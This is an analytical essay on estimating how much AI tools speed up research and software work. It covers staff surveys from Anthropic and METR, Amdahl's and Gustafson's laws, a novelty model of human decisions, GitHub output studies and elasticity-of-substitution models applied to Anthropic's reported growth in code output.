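Differences between the survey questions probably account for much of the gap. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks take with and without AI, which is uplift on new tasks. METR's own respondents gave a median of 3 when asked about speed, so the like-for-like comparison is between Anthropic's 4 and METR's 3, rather than 2 or less. Differences in the people and tools could easily explain the rest. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model that the public couldn't use, and 37% of METR's sample were academics or PhD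 students.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the system card, where Anthropic published the poll, left the meaning of "productivity uplift" unclear. On one reading, AI would be as useful as making every technical employee four times faster at all their work, including meetings as well as coding. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration and thinks a factor of 4 is very unlikely. Its own low-confidence guess was about 1.55. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less than making everyone four times faster, because a larger team has to divide up the work.

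Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the poll's uplift of 4 literally either. It wrote that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. That would be about 40, but by Redwood Research's rough model, making staff 5.3 times faster would be enough. A threshold of 40 makes more sense if the poll measured something looser, such as how much faster people felt.

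The poll is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's researchers found the model very useful on the work they gave it, but poor evidence of how much more research they did. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, cited in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The poll of 130 was at least much larger than the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had fewer than 20 respondents each.

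METR's survey has better questions but a weaker sample. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR designed two of the value questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. The gap between speed and value was also smaller than METR had expected, so some respondents may have still been thinking about speed when asked about value.

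METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results in only two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. In a third case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking their estimates were more accurate, because they knew how badly people had misjudged their speed before.

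Agreement between surveys doesn't show that the answers are accurate. METR's respondents recalled a gain in value of about 1.3 times for March 2025. METR notes that this roughly matches what developers in its early-2025 trial believed about their own speed. Those developers were actually slower with AI. The groups and tasks were different, so the survey respondents may have been right about themselves, but the match is evidence only that the two groups had similar beliefs.

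Surveys of staff also measure something different from a company's rate of progress, which depends on computing power as well as people. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that figure. If that figure and Redwood Research's model are both right, the gain from AI by autumn was probably well above the 1.55 that Redwood had guessed for Mythos Preview.

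### Comparing two models on one task

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) compares people using two different AI models, so nobody had to work without AI or imagine doing so. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

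Everyone had the same task, so nobody could switch to work that AI makes quick, and the script's running time gave an objective score. The factor of 1.8 is only the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would bring the total speedup to about 3.6, but the experiment had no group without AI to measure this. Participants were also given the goal of making a script faster, so the result is weak evidence about researchers who have to decide for themselves what is worth doing.

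## Amdahl's law applied to a research workflow

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a workflow from the share of the work that got faster and the size of the speedup on that share. A researcher who finishes one kind of task 1.8 times faster will speed up the whole week by less than that, because the week also contains planning, meetings and work that AI barely affects.

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the argument without an equation. For about ten years, some 40% of the instructions that computers executed had been data housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two thirds. Halving it would leave 20% and limit the speedup to 1 / 0.2, or 5, while cutting it by two thirds would leave about 13% and limit the speedup to about 7.5. He concluded that extra processors could achieve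 at most five to seven times the speed of one.

The equation takes one step to derive. Let the original work take one unit of time, let p be the share that AI speeds up, and let s be the speedup on that share. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p / s. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and an agent makes it ten times faster, the overall speedup S is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. If coding were instant, S would still be only 2. The maximum speedup is 1 / (1 − p), where 1 − p is the serial fraction, the share of the original work that does not speed up.

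The overall speedup depends heavily on p, which people mostly guess. Kwa uses 0.5 for AI researchers because that is roughly the median of the values people consider reasonable when asked. With the same tenfold speedup, a p of 0.3 gives an overall speedup of 1.37, and a p of 0.7 gives 2.70.

Near full automation, small errors in the automated share matter even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the ceiling formula when automated tasks are much faster than manual ones. Automating 98% of the work then gives a speedup of 50, and automating 99% gives 100, so an error of one percentage point here changes the predicted speedup by a factor of two.

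### Adding the work that AI creates

AI also creates work, such as writing prompts and reading output. If o is the time this takes, as a share of the original total, the formula becomes:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s + o)

With p = 0.5, s = 10 and o = 0.15, the new total is 0.70 and the gain falls from 1.82 to 1.43.

An o of 0.15 is not extreme. In the interview study *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), one software engineer estimated that reviewing code an AI had written in one go takes three to four times as long as generating it. Generation takes 0.05 in the example, so review would take 0.15 to 0.20. This is only one person's estimate. Some of that time also doesn't belong in o, because people had to review code written by hand too.

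A faster agent doesn't shorten the review, which depends on how much there is to read and how hard it is to follow. With o fixed at 0.15, instant coding would raise the gain only to 1 / 0.65, or 1.54. Cutting o from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise it by the same amount.

AI slows people down when the added work, o, is larger than the time saved, p − p / s, which is 0.45 here. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the added work must have exceeded the time saved by 19% of the original time.

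### Half the day before AI, or half the day now

Suppose someone says that coding takes half the day and that AI has made it four times faster. The overall speedup depends on whether they mean half the day before AI or half the day now. If they mean the day now, the numbers match METR's example of a researcher who spends half the day coding and half in meetings.

| When coding takes half of an eight-hour day | Same work without AI | Same work with AI | Speedup |
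|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 1 + 4 = 5 hours | 1.6 |
| With AI | 16 + 4 = 20 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 2.5 |

The most common mistake people make with Amdahl's law is probably to calculate p from how they divide their time after adopting AI. In the formula, p is a share of the time before AI. Anyone working from interaction logs is especially likely to make this mistake, because logs show how people divide their time now.

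Computer scientists made the same mistake for years with Amdahl's formula, which needs the serial share of the time one processor would take. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors for programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. The formula gives only about 110 to 200 for those shares, which seemed to refute it. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, pointed out that the percentages were shares of the time on the parallel machine. The one-processor shares are about a thousand times smaller, and the formula gives the correct speedups for them.

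With shares of today's time, the correct formula is the one Gustafson used. If q is the share of today's time that goes on the faster work, then:

S = (1 − q) + q × s

If coding fills half the day now (q = 0.5) and AI makes it 4 times faster (s = 4), the overall speedup is S = (1 − q) + q × s = 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. Without AI, coding would have filled p = q × s / S = 0.8, or 80%, of the time.

Ceilings need the same care. Suppose a project would take T hours without AI and the overall speedup so far is S, so it now takes T / S. If a share r of today's human time goes on work that has not sped up, that work takes r × T / S hours. Even if everything else became instant, those hours would remain:

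- Largest further speedup from today: (T / S) / (r × T / S) = 1 / r
- Largest total speedup from the start: T / (r × T / S) = S / r

With r = 0.5 and S = 4, people could work at most twice as fast as they do today, or eight times as fast as they did without AI. Treating 1 / r as the limit on the total speedup would give 2, which is less than the speedup of 4 they already have.

In LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026), Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI firm &above, estimates that review is now about half of a developer's job. If he is right and review gets no faster, developers can at most double their present speed. This limit applies only to further gains. The two ceilings also hold when r includes work that AI created, as long as that work does not shrink.

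Shi recommends working with times instead of percentages. Writing down the hours with and without AI, as in the table, makes the mistake hard to commit. For most research, though, the hours without AI are an estimate.

### When the premises hold

The arithmetic is correct, but applying it to real research requires four assumptions, none of which holds completely: the tasks stay the same, the share that AI can't speed up stays the same, the steps happen one after another, and each step needs the time people now spend on it.

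Gustafson disputed the assumption in Amdahl's law that the size of the task is fixed. Scientists who get a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, rather than the old one in less time. AI researchers seem to use AI assistance in a similar way, since they would not have done some of their AI-assisted work without it.

Kwa shows how poorly the assumption fits Anthropic's figures. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it. They would then need only twice as much code, but Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code output. A commenter on Kwa's post notes that the limit of two also depends on people moving their time to where it helps most and writing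 no wasted code.

Longer code doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, code changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when AI was allowed, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 still leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Anthropic's staff must therefore be producing more code for each unit of other work, unless coding took much more than half their time before. Some of that code may be nearly worthless, and some may replace other work they used to do.

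Shi describes a subtler way for the tasks to change. Some sorting methods compare every item with every other, so 1,000 items need about 500,000 comparisons. Ten workers who each sort 100 items need only about 50,000 in total, plus a little more to merge the piles. They finish far more than ten times faster, but one worker could also have sorted small piles and merged them. Shi recommends comparing against the best method available to a single worker. Likewise, AI-assisted research should be compared with what a sensible researcher would have done without AI.

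The share of work that AI can't speed up changes as tools improve. Amdahl noted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but added that the bottlenecks would not have been there if this were easy. Even modest help with the slow part is valuable. In the first example, making everything other than coding 1.3 times faster raises the overall gain from 1.82 to 2.30, which is more than instant coding alone could achieve. A calculation that holds the share at 50% excludes this improvement.

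It is also hard to know how much time a step needs. A code change may wait two days for approval and get 20 minutes of reading. A hurried review may take five minutes and miss a bug that wastes a day of someone's work. Researchers may still hold a weekly planning meeting only because experiments used to take a week, and could drop it without losing much. The log records what people did, so the only way to find out how much time a step needs is to shorten it and see whether the results get worse.

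### Total effort and the critical path

When steps overlap, saving human effort may not bring the result any sooner. The time to a result depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each can start only after the previous one finishes.

In a hypothetical project, one researcher plans for a day, then writes training code for six days while a colleague spends four days cleaning the data. The training run takes five days and needs no attention, and the analysis takes one person two days. The project uses 13 days of human work and takes 14 days from start to finish.

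| What AI speeds up | Human work | Speedup in effort | Start to finish | Speedup in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 days | 1 | 14 days | 1 |
| Data cleaning, to one day | 10 days | 1.3 | 14 days | 1 |
| Coding, to one day | 8 days | 1.63 | 12 days | 1.17 |
| Both | 5 days | 2.6 | 9 days | 1.56 |

Speeding up only the data cleaning saves three days of work but doesn't shorten the project, because the colleague would have finished before the code was ready anyway. If both steps are faster, the training run takes up five of the nine days, and a count of active human minutes would omit it.

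Human minutes are the right measure for estimating how much work a fixed staff can do, particularly when people work with other agents while they wait. Forecasting how soon the next model will arrive requires knowing the critical path. Finding that path requires a record of which results each step had to wait for, which session logs seldom include.

### Liang's novelty model

Liang applies Amdahl's reasoning to decisions. A task consists of E small decisions, and a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those. Checking, correcting and splitting up the work each add a cost per decision, written c_v, c_c and c_d, so total human effort is:

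H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

In one of Liang's simulated settings, 30% of decisions are novel. If specifying one decision counts as one unit, a task of 1,000 decisions takes the person 840 units: 300 for specifying, 50 for checking and about 490 for correcting the agent's mistakes. With a more accurate agent that catches 80% of its own errors, correction falls to about 39 units and the total to about 360, but specification still takes 300. The simulation leaves out splitting up the work.

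Liang's main claim is that a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort, even with a better agent, which only makes the number in brackets smaller. In the model, human effort stays proportional to task size until all four terms reach zero, at which point the agent can do everything alone.

The proportionality follows from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, so the simulations can't be evidence for it. It also doesn't rule out large reductions in human effort, which could fall a hundredfold on a given task while remaining proportional to task size. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask how quickly ν is falling, and Liang concludes much the same.

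| Assumption | What Liang expects if it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One instruction settles many decisions, so effort could grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | The jump to zero becomes less sharp, but effort stays proportional |
| Checking effort grows with the amount of output | Automated tests or formal proofs could make checking effort almost constant |
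| People know what they want from the start | In exploratory work they must keep reacting to results, so effort stays at least proportional |
| The agent does not learn during the task | Specification could grow only with the logarithm of task size |

Liang thinks the prediction that there is no middle ground is the one most likely to be wrong, and says it could fail if decisions are not independent or if the system learns. If learning made the chance that a decision is novel inversely proportional to the number already made, 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 specifications and 2,000 would need about 8.2. Liang considered learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system could do it.

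The independence assumption looks even weaker, because it already fails in ordinary coding. A developer who tells the agent once to put long lists on separate pages has given that instruction for every list in the project. Liang replies that, in practice, specification would still grow almost as fast as the task, but doesn't derive the rate.

Whether the effort of checking grows with the agent's output depends on the purpose of the review. To estimate an agent's error rate to within five percentage points, a person needs to check about 400 randomly chosen decisions, whether the agent made 10,000 or a million. But the effort of finding one rare and dangerous fault may well grow with the output.

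Liang's argument about reliability also seems to support the opposite conclusion. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, a person has to check its work every 22 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, they have to check every 223 steps. Liang argues that checks become rarer only slowly, since each extra nine of reliability takes about as much engineering as the last. But each extra nine also makes checks ten times rarer, which is a large reduction for the same amount of engineering.

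In a version of the model for teams, AI can reduce human effort much more than completion time. Liang divides the human work among team members and adds a coordination overhead that grows with the output of their agents. In an illustrative task of 5,000 decisions, agents that multiply each person's output by ten cut the basic human work to a tenth of what it is without AI. The shortest possible completion time falls only from 100 units to 55, and the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. Because people can share the work, novel decisions aren't serial in Amdahl's sense, although Liang describes them that way.

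### From code written to software released

The best large-scale test comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's confidential usage records. It measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged versions of a finished program). If later human work is the bottleneck, the gains from AI should be smaller at later stages.

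The study compared each developer's weekly output before and after adopting a tool, and matched each adopter with someone similarly active on the same date one year earlier. It used the earlier year because developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, and comparing adopters with them could have hidden part of the effect. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

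| Output per week | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
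| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink, and most of the loss comes early for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside the developer. Agents working alone are an exception at the pull-request stage because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to human work such as review and integration, and they estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Practitioners describe the same pattern. King told LeadDev that a project at &above used to have three or four pull requests open at a time and now has more than 20.

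The results support the idea of a human bottleneck but not the simplest version of Amdahl's law. If every release needed a fixed amount of code, lines and releases would have risen by the same percentage. With agents working alongside developers, lines rose to 8.4 times their earlier level and releases to 1.2 times, so code per release rose about sevenfold. Part of that increase is probably wordier code, and part may be projects that nobody finished. The releases may also have become larger or better, in which case the 20% rise in releases understates the gain. The study did not measure quality directly.

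A fixed share doesn't fit well either. If we treat the rise in lines of code as the speedup in coding, the autocomplete figures imply a p of about 0.13. With the same p, agents working alongside the developer should produce 13% more releases, but the observed increase was 20%. The margin of error on the autocomplete figure is wide enough to cover that difference, so it is weak evidence on its own. The evidence from the middle stages is stronger: a more detailed model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to autocomplete underpredicted these agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds. Agents appear to help with later stages as well as with writing code, which moves the bottleneck later in the workflow.

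Developers might also adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%. Even if busy periods explained the whole Docker increase, most of the 109% increase for agents would remain.

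The release figures are the least certain. A percentage change can't be calculated from a starting level of zero, so the researchers dropped everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. Among Claude Code users, that left 2,800 of about 17,300. The figures therefore exclude anyone for whom AI made a first release possible, and the top and bottom rows of the table describe different groups of people. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but by only about 1% among users of GitHub's own in-editor agent and 0.2% among Codex users. The last two figures are not distinguishable from zero, and the study can't show whether the tools or their users account for the difference.

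The averages also give every developer equal weight. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. The second figure is probably closer to what full-time engineers at an AI company would see.

Software still needs users after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are worse or people have limited attention for new ones, and these data aren't enough to tell which.

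Some of the bottleneck may come from how work is organised. In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says the findings reflect workflows designed before AI, and suggests smaller teams and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. A company that did this could ship more with the same models.

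## When more code can make up for less of something else

Applying Amdahl's law to research assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought, but researchers can often substitute one for the other. Suppose a researcher must pick one of ten settings for a training run. They could spend a day using theory and past results to predict the best one, or they could test all ten. If each test takes half a day to set up, predicting saves four days. If an agent cuts the set-up to 15 minutes of the researcher's time, testing all ten takes two and a half hours of that time and probably gives a more reliable answer.

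When researchers can replace some of their thinking with quickly written code, thinking limits progress less than the share of the day it used to take would suggest. The Claude agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision project did something somewhat similar, making up for mediocre guesses with many attempts. But someone then has to interpret ten results instead of one, and no number of tests can establish whether the question was worth asking.

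### A model with adjustable proportions

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for calculating output from the amounts of different inputs. A common version assumes a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity measures how much people change their mix of inputs when one input starts to take more or less human time relative to the others. Suppose the human time needed per unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work. With an elasticity of 0.5, people choose about 0.5% more code per unit of other work, and with an elasticity of 2, they choose about 2% more. With an elasticity of zero, they never change the mix.

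Let M be the amount of code a researcher produces with AI, as a multiple of the amount before, and let O be the same multiple for all other work. Let β be the share of time that coding took before AI, and σ the elasticity. The uplift U, meaning uplift in value, is:

U = (β × M^ρ + (1 − β) × O^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Now suppose that AI makes coding g times faster per hour, that other work gets no faster, and that people divide their time to get the most value. The formula becomes:

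U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, the formula becomes 1 / ((1 − β) + β / g), which is Amdahl's law with β in place of p and g in place of s. With σ = 1, the exponent's denominator is zero, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches U = g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. In this case people divide their time as they did before, so code output grows by exactly g, and U = M^β.

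For a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and now codes ten times faster, the elasticity makes a large difference:

| Elasticity σ | Uplift U | Share of time on code afterwards | Growth in code M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.82 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 24% | 4.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 91% | 18.2 |

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) works through a smaller case, a fivefold speedup on 10% of a person's time. Output rises by 8.7% with an elasticity of zero, 17.5% with an elasticity of one and 40% with an elasticity of two. If the 10% is a share of time after AI instead of before, the gains are 40%, 17.5% and 8.7%, respectively. An analyst who knows the speedup and one time share therefore can't say much about uplift without the elasticity.

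### What Anthropic's eightfold figure counts

Growth in code output is easier to observe than the speedup per hour. The best-known figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay also gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024 but began to rise in 2025, so eight times the 2021–2025 average would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

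"Typical" may also mislead. In an analysis METR published in July 2026, Kwa describes the figure as total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few very heavy users of agents could raise it a lot. A contributor is anyone who wrote code for the company in the past twelve months. The average would fall if salespeople started coding and rise if occasional contributors stopped, but Kwa doubts that either effect is large.

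The figure also covers more than research, because Anthropic sells software. If most of the growth came from people who don't do research, research would have sped up less than the total suggests. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, but says it doesn't reward people for writing more of them, which removes one reason to pad the code.

Agents do seem to have caused much of the increase. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted the new tools. According to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the researchers compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so some may have started just as a busy project began.

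### Why the answer stays near 2.8

Kwa starts from the eightfold growth in code and works back to uplift. With half of the old working time spent coding and an elasticity of one, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. For other elasticities, Kwa uses the fact that growth in code equals the speedup per hour multiplied by the change in time spent coding. If s is the new share of time on code:

M = g × s / β

Combining this with the best division of time gives M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). Setting M to 8 then determines the speedup and the uplift for each elasticity.

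| Elasticity σ | Uplift | Share of time on code now | Speedup per hour of coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | About 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

Between elasticities of 0.5 and 2, uplift stays within 3% of 2.83. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* attributes this to two effects that nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding, so producing about eight times as much code requires a speedup of more than eight times per hour, but the extra code is worth less. When code is a good substitute, people spend more time coding, so the speedup per hour is smaller, but the extra code is worth more.

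The near-perfect cancellation is a coincidence of the number eight. For elasticities close to one, Kwa derives the proportional change in uplift as:

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × ((ln M)² / 2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

The middle term is zero when ln M = 2, which makes M about 7.4. At 8 it is only 0.08.

The figure also implies that the elasticity is above zero, because at zero code could grow no more than other work, which can at most double. Kwa also rules out values below 0.5, because they would require researchers to code more than 23 times faster per hour while spending less than 17% of their time on it. Ruling them out seems reasonable for mid-2026, but it assumes that researchers had a good use for all the code they merged. Someone confident that code is a poor substitute for thought could conclude from the same figure that much of the code was a waste of time.

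The share of time researchers used to spend coding affects the uplift far more than the elasticity does. Kwa holds this share at 0.5 and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. With an elasticity of one, a share of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.87 and a share of 0.7 gives 4.29. The uplift falls below 2 if the share is less than a third. Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't speed up anything besides coding. If it made other work 1.3 times faster, the central figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

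The multiple for Anthropic's code output has since risen from eight to more than 45 in the third quarter, according to 金融界's brief on the company's securities filing. With a multiple of 45, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at an elasticity of one and 12.2 at an elasticity of two, so the estimate is now sensitive to the elasticity. Even the middle figure would mean that researchers became more than twice as productive in a single quarter. It seems more likely that lines of code are now a weaker measure of the amount of research done than they were in the spring.

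### Two kinds of code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing the code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa's second model therefore separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. The speedup on high-stakes code is set to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up low-stakes code 27-fold, it speeds up high-stakes code threefold. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 between the two kinds of code and 1 between code and other work.

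Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, and gets an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

| Low-stakes share of old coding time | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | Uplift, Kwa | Uplift, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.4 |

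The last column corrects an apparent slip. Kwa assumes that people divided their time well before AI, but the formula for the value of code is consistent with this only when high-stakes and low-stakes code had equal shares. In the 90% row, an extra line of high-stakes code would have been worth nine times as much as an extra low-stakes line, so researchers should already have been writing more of it. With weights that make the old division optimal, uplift ranges from roughly 2.4 to 2.8, which is close to the published range, but it now rises with the share of low-stakes code instead of falling.

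### How much of the eightfold growth is real

Kwa thinks three problems could plausibly bring uplift below 2. If half of the old time was spent coding and the elasticity is one, uplift is the square root of the growth in useful code. For uplift to be below 2, more than half of the eightfold increase would have to be illusory.

Wordier code is the easiest of the three to put a number on. Dividing the eightfold growth by the low, central and high estimates from METR's first trial gives:

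| Correction | Growth in useful code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.83 |
| Code 1.22 times as long | 6.6 | 2.56 |
| Code 1.83 times as long (central estimate) | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| Code 2.57 times as long | 3.1 | 1.76 |

With the central estimate, Kwa's two-kinds model gives 1.84 to 2.08, and the recalculated version gives 1.9 to 2.1. The central estimate comes from ten developers using AI models from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026.

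Kwa argues that wordier code can't explain much more than a factor of two of the rise in code per person, because of when the rise happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times the baseline, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced. Even if wordiness explained all of the first 2.5-fold rise, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would give an uplift of about 1.8.

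More recent figures weaken this argument. According to 박정환's summary, commits per engineer have risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Over roughly the same period, lines per person rose 18-fold, from 2.5 to more than 45 times the baseline. If the two figures cover similar people, the average commit is now about three and a half times as long. Engineers may be committing larger pieces of finished work at once. They may also have stopped reading the code closely enough to trim it, which Kwa had warned could happen with very fast coding.

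Barely useful code is harder to measure. It includes code from Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Kwa thinks uplift could fall below 2 if AI speeds up such work more than 20-fold and the resulting code is 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of the merged lines are worth a tenth as much as the rest. The eightfold growth is then equivalent to 4.4-fold growth, and uplift is 2.1. If three quarters of the lines are worth that little, uplift is 1.6. These discounts can count the same problem twice, because the CES formula already assumes that each extra line is worth less than the one before.

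People may also code more than they should because working with agents is fun. Kwa gives no figure for this effect, but one can be calculated from the model. Suppose the best division of time is still half and half, but researchers spend 70% of their time on code because they enjoy it. Their other work falls to 0.3 / 0.5, or 60% of its old level. With an elasticity of one, uplift is the square root of 8 × 0.6, or 2.19 instead of 2.83. If they spend 80% of their time on code, uplift is 1.79.

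Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers are producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. That would make uplift about 1.6. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out Rush's numbers, though they are guesses, as are most of the alternatives.

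### What logs could settle

Logs could come closer to settling the objection about wordiness than any of the others. A company could take samples of AI-written and human-written code that do similar jobs, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much of each is left. The samples would need to include research code as well as production code, because people have less reason to tidy a script they will run once.

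Logs can only partly show whether code is useful. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents and people wrote in the same month, in the same folder and under the same person's name. According to 박정환, they found no difference in how often the two kinds of code were later deleted or reverted. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but code can also survive because no one uses it, as with a dashboard that no one opens. Records of which scripts people ran again, and which results they used in later decisions, would be better evidence, though they would still undervalue a check that rarely finds a problem but saves the project when it does.

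Measured time shares could pin down the elasticity. Cunningham shows that the shares before and after AI are enough if the speedup is known:

σ = 1 + ln((s / (1 − s)) / (β / (1 − β))) / ln g

When the growth in code output (M) is known, the speedup in coding per hour is g = M × β / s, where β and s are the shares of researchers' time spent coding before and after the change. If coding fell from 50% of their time to 30% while code output rose eightfold, coding became 13.3 times faster per hour and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is about 0.67. If the share had stayed the same, the elasticity would be one.

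An analyst would first have to decide which hours count as coding. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week editing code by hand, 40% directing agents and checking their code, and 50% on everything else. Counting only the editing gives an elasticity of 0.4, while counting all the work of getting code gives an elasticity of 1. The broader count is correct here because the speedup is measured against all the human time spent getting the code. Interaction logs cover much of that time but not the rest of the week, so the analyst would also need calendars or screen records.

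Existing data conflict on whether coding's share of developers' work has gone up or down. In the survey by Sergeyuk and colleagues, 56.5% of developers said that AI had reduced their coding time and 14.5% said it had increased it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Hoffmann and colleagues in which access to Copilot raised coding's share of developers' activity by 5.4 percentage points and cut project management's by 10. That study used data from 2022 to 2024 and measured activity on GitHub, not hours. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) found no trade-off between writing and reviewing code, as developers did more of both in weeks when they used Copilot more.

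Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. This could mean that people have moved time from coding to other work, which would suggest an elasticity below one. But the company also tripled in size over a year, and bigger companies tend to hold more meetings.

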